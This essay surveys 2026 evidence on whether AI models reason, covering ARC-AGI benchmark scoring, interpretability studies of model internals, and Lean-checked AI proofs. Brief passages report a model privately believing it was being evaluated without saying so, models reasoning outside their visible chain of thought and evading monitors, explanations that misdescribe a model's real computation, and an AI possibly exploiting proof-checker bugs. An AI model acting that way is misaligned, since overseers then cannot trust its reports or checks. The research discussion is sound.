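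The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* called that score clear evidence that the best models were far below human-level general intelligence, but added that a human-level score would not be evidence of such intelligence. These two claims can't both be strictly true. If failing a test lowers the probability that a system has an ability, passing it must raise that probability, even if only slightly.

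By early 2026, Google's Gemini Deep Think had reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize listed people at 100%, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that ARC Prize's own data imply a figure of about 53% for the people it tested. The 100% came from including only puzzles that at least two people had solved. An earlier version of the post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, points out that this rule lets in some puzzles that most people fail. If nine people try a puzzle that each has a one-in-nine chance of solving, at least two will succeed about 26% of the time. Participants also had 90 minutes rather than a set number of puzzles, so they could earn more by skipping hard ones, and their results may understate what people can do when they persist.

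ARC Prize came to suspect that models had been trained for the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do this without seeing any private puzzle. The developer would have a model generate and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions by program, and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process millions of times. The private puzzles would then no longer be truly unfamiliar to the model. As evidence, the paper cites a chain of thought in which Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC files use those numbers for those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

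This shows that the model had learned ARC's format well, which weakens the assumption that the solver had never seen this kind of problem before. That assumption was what made ARC scores such strong evidence. But the model could have learned the format from ARC files and discussions of them, which have been on the web since 2019, so this doesn't show that it was trained on millions of similar puzzles, or how much such training would have raised its score.

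### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small games, which ARC Prize calls environments. ARC Prize published 25 of them and kept 110 private, and it designed the private ones to be harder and to work differently. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to find a way through a maze with guards and moving patrols.

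A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the first results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two scores measure different things. The 100% means that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game finished it. The AI score depends on both how far a system got and how many moves it used.

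For each completed level, the rule compares the system's number of moves, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h / a)²

A system that uses twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, each level's weight equals its number, so the weights add up to 15. A system that completes the first four levels at the baseline number of moves and fails the last therefore scores 10/15, or 67%.

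At launch, h was the number of moves used by the second-best person on that level. Critics objected that this compared AI with exceptional players, although the announcement referred to "humans". ARC Prize changed the rule in April and explained why in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. It based h on the median person who completed the level, because a lucky early choice could decide who came second. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a player who did well throughout would not lose a perfect score because of one weak level. A cap on each game still keeps the total at or below 100%. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

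momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, still called the comparison "basically p-hacking", partly because the median leaves out everyone who failed. The objection is fair. In ARC Prize's data for the public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. A typical participant would have scored well below 100%.

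The gap between people and AI in March was still real. After the change, *ARC-AGI-3* listed the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.5%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves, so any level it completes earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. At 0.5%, the model therefore completed at most an eighth of the levels, counted by weight, which is less than two levels of a five-level game. By contrast, in the game that only 2 of 14 people finished, at least ten of the 14 completed six of the nine levels.

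### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

The gap closed within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, gives two scores for the same model on the same private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses, the software that controls a model's memory, tools and inputs during a test.

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses the record when it grows too long. The reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, mattered far more in the standard harness.

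| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in total with the adapter, so the adapter's advantage did not come from having the model do more work. The most likely explanation is that Astra could work out nearly all the games, but in the standard harness it often failed to write down what it would need later and had to work it out again.

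ARC Prize had been wary of harnesses because people can build a solution into them. Before the launch, a team at Duke University wrote one that let a model use Python to search its record of past moves. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as proof that engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. The example falls short of proof because the game with the big gain is not among the three that the paper lists as the harness's targets, so the harness seems to have carried over to it.

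The provider adapter contains no strategies for ARC. It gives a model a memory of what it was thinking a moment ago, which every human player has, so 99.9% is the more natural figure for a comparison with people. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies and for measuring progress since March, when models also had to rely on what they wrote in their replies. OpenAI highlighted the higher score in its announcement (EconoTimes, 2026). ARC Prize now publishes both scores and still thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

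Astra's move count was more surprising than its score. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after AI could finish the games.

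The comparison favours Astra in two ways. ARC Prize paid participants a bonus for each game they finished, not for using few moves, so they had little reason to think before trying a move. The rule also counts only moves, and a model can do any amount of computation between them. But neither point explains how Astra finished the games, because a system that tried moves blindly would have needed far more moves than people did.

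Astra's notes give some idea of what it had learned. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan, in its own shorthand, for moving coloured parts. The experiments with hints and swapped traces showed that written steps can be a poor guide to how a model reached an answer. But in the standard harness the notes are the only memory carried from one move to the next, so they had to contain whatever Astra knew about a game beyond what was on the screen.

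This is strong evidence that Astra can form a workable model of an unfamiliar game and plan with it, though it is less certain how unfamiliar the games were. OpenAI could have trained Astra on similar games, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the earlier benchmarks, and ARC Prize's account of the result doesn't cover Astra's training. This is a less likely explanation for a score of 99.9% than it was for ARC-AGI-2, because the private games have different mechanics.

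ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It repeated this in September, while calling Astra's result a step change in what leading models can do. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems.

Specialised systems have improved as well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of the foundation's annual contest, released on 4 December. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, outside the contest, scored 100% with the provider adapter. All the winning entries can run offline, without a commercial model such as Astra. If a system prepared for ARC-AGI-3 can reach 73%, a score of 63% or 73% does not by itself show broad ability. Such a score is stronger evidence when it comes from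 a general-purpose model that nobody prepared for the games.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

*Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, from Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, examines whether models that solve ARC-type puzzles have found the rule the designer intended. The group looked at the rules behind models' answers on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles built around single ideas such as "inside". Beger and colleagues report that a model can produce a correct grid through an unintended shortcut, or find a plausible rule and then fail to carry it out. Accuracy can therefore overstate or understate what a model has grasped.

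In *PotARCin*, published in September 2026, Beger and colleagues tested the same rule in five further ways. After seeing a puzzle's examples, a model had to do each of the following in a separate session:

- write a program that applies the rule;
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it;
- make up a new pair that does;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

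On the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, three proprietary models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) produced the right output grid for 84% to 89% of puzzles, and two open-weight models did so for 63% and 73%. The five models both produced the right grid and passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58% of puzzles, a drop of 25 to 52 percentage points. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, the models did both on 1% to 8%.

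Much of the drop comes from requiring models to pass all five tests, just as all-or-nothing marking lowers scores on long answers. A model that passed one test on a puzzle was more likely to pass the others, so the models did better than they would have if the results were independent. The new puzzles were also harder, and most models ran at low reasoning effort.

Beger and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4's failures came from a poor grasp of the rule or from ordinary unreliability, using 20 puzzles on which it had already passed every test. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five different tests once each, and in 20.2% when given one kind of test five times. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it almost disappears when the test that asks for a new pair is excluded (15.0% against 14.4%). Most failures on these puzzles therefore look like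 lapses that repeated testing of any kind would find.

The researchers also report that when a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong, its answer matched its program's output only about a fifth of the time. They call this a sign of "Potemkin" understanding, a convincing front with little behind it. But a correct program's output will nearly always differ from a wrong answer, so the low figure is almost inevitable. The more important finding is that models sometimes state a rule correctly and then misapply it, much as they could write a program for the Tower of Hanoi but not reliably list the moves.

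The models had the most trouble spotting people's mistakes. On the new puzzles, they accepted between 47% and 71% of people's wrong outputs as correct. Some of those outputs may fit another rule that is consistent with the examples, like the rule about regions in the grey-cell puzzle. A model that accepted such an output would lose a point for a defensible judgement.

Beger and colleagues did not give people the five tests. For the new puzzles, they checked only that at least one of two or three team members could produce the right output. They expect someone who has learned a rule to recognise it, repair it and apply it in reverse, which is plausible for easy puzzles. But a person who solves a hard puzzle might also fail one of the five tests, so the scores don't yet show that models understand the rules less well than people who get the same answers.

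## Can the inside of a model show that it reasons?

Beger and colleagues had to use a model's answers to infer which rule it had found, as in any test of behaviour. But anyone with a model's parameters can record the numbers it computes, change some of them and run it again. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, use this access to look for the procedure that produces the answers.

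The numbers inside a network are unlabeled, so researchers have to work out what they represent. Most disputes about this kind of evidence are over how much of the resulting interpretation comes from the network and how much from the researchers' tools.

### Reading a board from a list of moves

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small program that tries to read a particular fact from these activations. To build one, researchers run the network on many inputs for which they already know the fact, record the activations at one layer, train the probe on part of the record and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score for each possible value c of the fact and picks the highest:

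score(c) = w_c · h + b_c

Here h is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w_c and the constant b_c.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues tried this on Othello-GPT, a small transformer they trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. The researchers gave the network only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, it chose an illegal move about 0.01% of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the network did almost as well when the researchers removed all the games with one particular opening from the training data, so it could not have been relying on memorized games.

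Li's group then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Their best probe, a small neural network, was wrong about 1.7% of the time. On a network with random parameters, the same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time.

A probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. The position of the discs follows from the moves, so a powerful enough probe could work out the position from activations that only list the moves. John Hewitt and Percy Liang had shown this risk in 2019 by assigning random labels to words, which some probes learned nearly as well as they learned grammar.

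A probe's failure can mislead too. Li's linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, which suggested that the network stored the board in some complicated form. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes worked well when they were trained to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The network did store the board in a simple form, but the first probes were trained on labels that didn't match it.

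An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations partway through a game until the probe's output showed the same board with one disc flipped. They then ran the later layers on the altered activations and compared the network's top-rated moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made about 0.1 errors per board on average, compared with about 2.7 when the activations were unchanged. It did just as well on altered boards that no legal game could reach. A network that chose its moves by matching the list against remembered games would not be expected to respond this way.

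### Adding with waves

The intervention on Othello-GPT showed what the network kept track of but not how it did so. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out the complete procedure a network used for a much smaller task. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to add them and keep the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The training data contained 30% of the possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest, but much later in training it became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen.

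By analysing the parameters, they found that the network turned each number into a set of waves. For a frequency k, it represents a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/113, and does the same for b. It multiplies these values together to obtain the waves for a + b, using the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It then gives each possible answer c a score that adds up, over several frequencies,

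cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This term is exactly 1 when c is the right answer. One frequency would not be enough, because a wrong answer can score almost as high. For 100 + 50 and k = 14, the right answer, 37, scores 1, and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. At k = 35, another frequency that the network used, 45 scores −0.99, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network used five frequencies. Removing them ruined its answers, while removing the others did not make its answers worse.

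Schoolchildren don't add this way, but the procedure is general within its task, and it is the strongest evidence from research on network internals that a network can learn an algorithm. It also bears on the argument about sudden abilities, because Nanda and colleagues measured the wave procedure separately from the memorised answers and found that it developed gradually, well before accuracy on new pairs jumped.

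### A bag of heuristics

Larger models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text did it less systematically. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined four of them, including Llama 3 and GPT-J, and found a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm or a table of memorised sums. The bag is a collection of neurons that each respond to a narrow pattern in the numbers and make certain answers more likely. A neuron here is a single unit in one of a layer's processing blocks. One might respond when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raise the probability of every number in that range.

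No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. If one neuron makes results from 150 to 180 more likely and another does the same for results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both, and a third rule can narrow these to one. When Nikankin's group switched off the neurons for a rule, the model's accuracy fell on the problems that rule covered.

Whether this counts as a general procedure depends on which problems the heuristics cover. A model that combines them can answer sums it has never seen, which a table of memorized answers can't do. But its accuracy on a given problem depends on how many good rules happen to cover it, and the rules may not extend to longer numbers. This would help explain why GPT-3's accuracy fell steeply from three digits to four, and perhaps why GPT-J did better with common numbers, although Nikankin and colleagues did not test either explanation.

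### How to trace a circuit

In the most widely discussed study of this kind, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers set out to trace a commercial model's computation from the prompt to the answer. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku. They could not read the computation directly from the neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Their method, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes, works around this problem in five steps.

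1. Train a replacement for the model's neurons, made of "features" that are mostly inactive and that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The version for Claude had 30 million features.
2. Run the replacement on a single prompt. Copy the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, and add an error term wherever the replacement's activity differs from the original's.
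3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The result is a network of causes called an attribution graph. Remove the parts that contribute little.
4. Label the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
5. Go back to the original model, suppress or activate the groups, and check that the answer changes as the graph predicts.

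The last step matters most because the graph describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effects. They warn that their technique guarantees some of the predicted effects on features in earlier layers, so they give most weight to changes in Claude's output.

### From Dallas to Sacramento

The simplest example asks Claude to complete a statement about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answers "Austin". It could have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have remembered a similar sentence. The graph contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. The interventions gave these results:

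| Change inside Claude | What Claude then answers |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | The capital of some other state |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | Something other than a capital |
| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" features | Sacramento |

The last result is hard to explain by a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, because the prompt still contained "Dallas" and nobody had inserted anything about Sacramento. Claude's later layers must have taken whichever state they were given and looked up its capital. Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step one, so in this case Claude both reasoned and used a shortcut.

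This joins two recalled facts, which is a modest amount of reasoning, but a system that can use the result of one lookup in another can answer questions that nobody has written down. The substitution worked less smoothly for places that are not US states. The researchers had to strengthen the substituted features more to change the answer, which suggests that these features fitted the circuit less well.

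Claude also planned ahead when it wrote rhymes. Given a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there made Claude write a different line ending in "habit". Across 25 other poems, inserting a chosen word at the line break made Claude end the line with that word 70% of the time. The same intervention had no effect at the other points in the poem that the researchers tested.

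This counts against the argument that a language model can't reason because it only predicts the next token. Claude does produce one token at a time, but its choice of "like" in the middle of the line depended on a word it had not yet written. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether Claude had written the other half without a plan or their tool had missed it.

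### Addition one way, explanation another

To add 36 and 59, Claude ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other found the last digit using a stored rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to add and to explain addition separately, and that its explanations imitate those in its training data.

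The method can give exact answers even though it relies on an estimate. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so an estimate within four of the true sum, combined with the exact last digit, always gives the right answer. Schoolchildren also memorise the table of single-digit sums that the model stores. The method's weakness is that longer numbers need an estimate that is more precise relative to their size. Unless it writes out the steps, a model with a fixed stock of estimates probably can't add twenty-digit numbers, which a child can do by carrying digits.

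The best evidence that Claude had learned something general came from outside arithmetic. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The citation doesn't present an addition problem, so a table of remembered sums would be useless without something that recognised the need to add.

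### The prompts that gave no answer

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They call their published examples existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample".

The bias probably favours prompts where the computation has clean intermediate steps, as it does for the Dallas question, because the tool looks for features that match recognisable concepts. Where Claude relies on thousands of weak associations, the graph is likely to be unreadable, and the researchers would move on to another prompt. The tool's failures prevent anyone from using the study to estimate how often Claude reasons, though they don't show that it wasn't reasoning on those prompts.

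Some of the interventions were also much stronger than anything in normal use. In one experiment, Claude gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers then used synonym features from an English prompt to switch the operation from opposites to synonyms, and Claude gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. This is good evidence that the operation doesn't depend on the language, but the researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their natural strength. An intervention that large could put a network into states it never normally enters, though such a state would be unlikely to produce a sensible French word.

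### Accurate directions on an impossible map

A network's internal representation can be right for one question without being coherent overall. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested for this in 2024 with transformers they trained on turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan. The networks gave legal turns almost every time. The researchers then ran two tests that a network with a coherent map should pass. It should allow the same continuations after any two routes that end at the same junction and head for the same destination, and it should be able to distinguish routes that end at different junctions.

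The networks did badly on these checks. Vafa's group reconstructed the street map that best fitted one network's directions, and it contained nonexistent streets that ran over the top of others. The flaw also made routes fail where a taxi driver who knows the city would find another way. Forcing a detour at about 1% of turns cut one network's share of successful routes from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

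The same tests gave a better result for Othello. A network trained on random games passed, but one trained on championship games did not, perhaps because strong players visit a narrower range of positions. This agrees with Li's finding, since the Othello-GPT with a clean internal board was also trained on random games. In 2025 Vafa and others trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the orbits well. But when they fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, its outputs implied incorrect laws of gravity that differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

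These networks were small and each covered only one subject, so the results don't carry over directly to Claude or GPT-6. But they do show that a successful probe or a single successful intervention isn't enough to establish a world model. The California swap tested only one step in one chain of reasoning, so it doesn't show that Claude's representation of geography is consistent.

### When any algorithm fits any network

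A more basic objection concerns intervention itself. To claim that a network runs a certain algorithm, researchers need a map, φ, from its activations to the algorithm's variables. In the Dallas case one of the variables is "state". They can then take the activations h from the Dallas prompt, swap in the value of "state" from a prompt about Oakland, and translate back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with "state" set to California)

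A swap counts as a success if the network, continuing from h′, gives the answer that the algorithm would give. The share of successful swaps measures how well the algorithm describes the network.

Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that this measure becomes worthless if φ can be any function. Under mild conditions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations and that some setting of the activations can produce each answer, there is always a φ that makes any algorithm fit any network perfectly. Such a map can assign to each combination of variables any activations that lead to the required answer. The map itself then carries out the algorithm, so the perfect fit is not evidence that the network does.

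Sutter's group also showed that this can happen in practice. One standard task asks a model to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The group took language models with random parameters, which can't do the task, and trained flexible maps that matched the models to an algorithm for the task with 100% success.

The result is most serious for interventions in which researchers train a flexible map to make their hypothesis succeed. Li's original probe was a small neural network, so the objection applies more strongly to his intervention than to Nanda's later version, which changed the board by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations. Lindsey and colleagues trained their features to reproduce Claude's activity in general, not to turn Austin into Sacramento, and they chose their labels before testing, so the answer is unlikely to have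 come from the tool itself. They still had some freedom in how they grouped the features and how strongly they changed them.

Restricting φ to simple maps avoids the trivial result, but it requires assuming that networks store information simply. Sutter and colleagues argue that this assumption needs its own evidence. In 2026, most of the argument about individual neurons was, in effect, about whether such evidence exists.

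### Back to single neurons

If individual neurons were readable, researchers could trace circuits in the network itself and would not need a replacement with 30 million features. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons gave as compact a description as the learned features researchers had adopted in their place, and they used neurons to trace circuits from end to end. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argued that the field had misread its classic evidence for tangled neurons.

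Goodfire's measurements of an open model from the Qwen family followed in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised blocks at each step raised its error in predicting text by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. Predicting how strongly the neuron activates on each token was harder, and substituting those predictions for the real neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

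Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. In one example, a neuron promotes the word "John" in response to both a question about password-cracking software, for the program John the Ripper, and a question about the Bible, for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks incoherent if one considers only the questions that activate it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Individual facts were still spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

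The same researchers report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained for the task.

A procedure made of readable parts is also unreadable if it has too many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's first measurement on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. A person could check the label on any one of these neurons, but no one could follow how 286,000 of them interact to produce one token, and a chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens.

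### Reading the intermediate results

Other work in 2026 tried to identify the concepts active in a model at a given moment, rather than map its circuits. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens. It measures how small changes in a layer's activations affect the model's later output, averages this effect over many texts, and uses the average to turn activations into a list of words the model is ready to use. They report that models keep a small, privileged set of concepts available for reporting and for flexible internal reasoning, alongside much more automatic processing.

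Anthropic asked outsiders to comment. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* called the evidence that models have a working memory for intermediate results compelling, and predicted that the lens would be useful but limited in practice. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) welcomed the result as an analogue of the "global workspace" that their theory places at the centre of human consciousness. Their comparison comes closer than anything else in this section to claiming that models reason by the kind of process people use. But it concerns how information becomes available across a system, and two systems could share that arrangement yet reach their conclusions by quite different steps.

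Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since described a version of the lens that finds the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present this as a preliminary result.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that describes activations in whole sentences. One copy of a model learns to write the descriptions, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activations from them. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. However, nothing in the training rewards a description for being true, so a fluent description needs the same suspicion as a fluent chain of thought.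 For this reason, the researchers checked their main cases with other methods.

### Who accepts this evidence in late 2026

Interpretability researchers mostly accept that models carry out some multi-step computation internally. People outside the field have been less receptive. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) wrote that he and his colleagues were used to responses ranging "from skepticism to dismissal", even as their successes multiplied.

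Interpretability researchers have also narrowed their aims. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim at a full understanding of a network's mechanisms but now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text has gone well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it. Lindsey does not yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main defence.

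This change suits safety engineers better than it suits people who want to know whether models reason. A monitor is useful if its readings usually coincide with bad behaviour, even if what it detects doesn't cause that behaviour. To show that a model reached a conclusion by a general procedure, researchers need to know that the intermediate steps caused the answer and that the same steps work on other problems. They can establish this by tracing the model's computation and intervening on it, which is slow.

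Evidence from inside the model is becoming more necessary because models now do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning in its chain of thought, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The circuits that researchers have traced in convincing detail are for naming a state capital, finding a rhyme and adding two-digit numbers. These circuits make it hard to argue that language models never reason internally, but they are very far from explaining how a model finds a proof.

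## What did mathematicians accept once AI proved open problems?

Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how its author found it, so checking one from an AI system avoids much of the difficulty of interpreting a chain of thought or tracing a circuit. If the problem was open, the model can't have memorised the answer, unless someone had published it without the experts noticing. A system that only recalled stored answers would almost never produce a correct proof of something nobody had proved, so such a proof is very strong evidence that the system did more than recall. Like other right answers, though, it is poor evidence that the model reasons as people do.

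### What a Lean check covers

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that about a century ago David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, "A" and "A implies B". A program can check such a list, but Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article in that form. Lean makes the idea practical. Its kernel, a small program, checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the proof's author, human or machine.

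Eight days before the announcement of the Riemann proof, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises. The Lean and Mathlib communities used them as their criteria:

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? The Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted the wording.
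2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. Does it prove that statement and not a similar one? Two independent tools compared the two and found them identical.
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Several other checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof.

The first question needs human judgement. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number n above 2 is the sum of two primes, p and q. Someone might write this in Lean as n − p − q = 0. But Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 4 − 7 − 11 also equals 0, and any two large enough primes satisfy the formula. Lean would accept a short, valid proof of this statement, but it would not be a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

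Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that bugs in proof-checking kernels have in the past allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug. Checking the proof with a second kernel written by someone else is a good defence, since that kernel is unlikely to contain the same mistake. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running a second kernel on the 1,484,729 declarations behind the main theorems, without errors. He also confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

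According to Aaronson, by 20 November nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed. A certificate doesn't show whether the result is new, who had the ideas or how many attempts failed, and most of the later disputes were about these questions.

### From olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Live Science reported that Google's Gemini Deep Think did so within the contest's time limit, whereas an earlier system had needed several days of computing after people translated the problems into a formal language. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point, because mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began trying them. But olympiad problems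 have known answers, and contestants spend about an hour and a half on each.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made that comparison in a comment that Willison (2025) reprinted. Litt wrote that good research takes months or years and that it was "obviously not" clear that AI would soon prove the Riemann hypothesis. He added that the obstacles he could see, such as long-term planning, might soon be overcome, and the proof arrived sixteen months later.

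The first claims that AI had solved open problems were wrong. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them. In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney used ChatGPT to find a published solution to one he had been looking into. He and Mark Sellke, who was on leave at OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another 11, according to Scientific American. Early announcements said AI had solved these problems, but it had found answers already in the literature.

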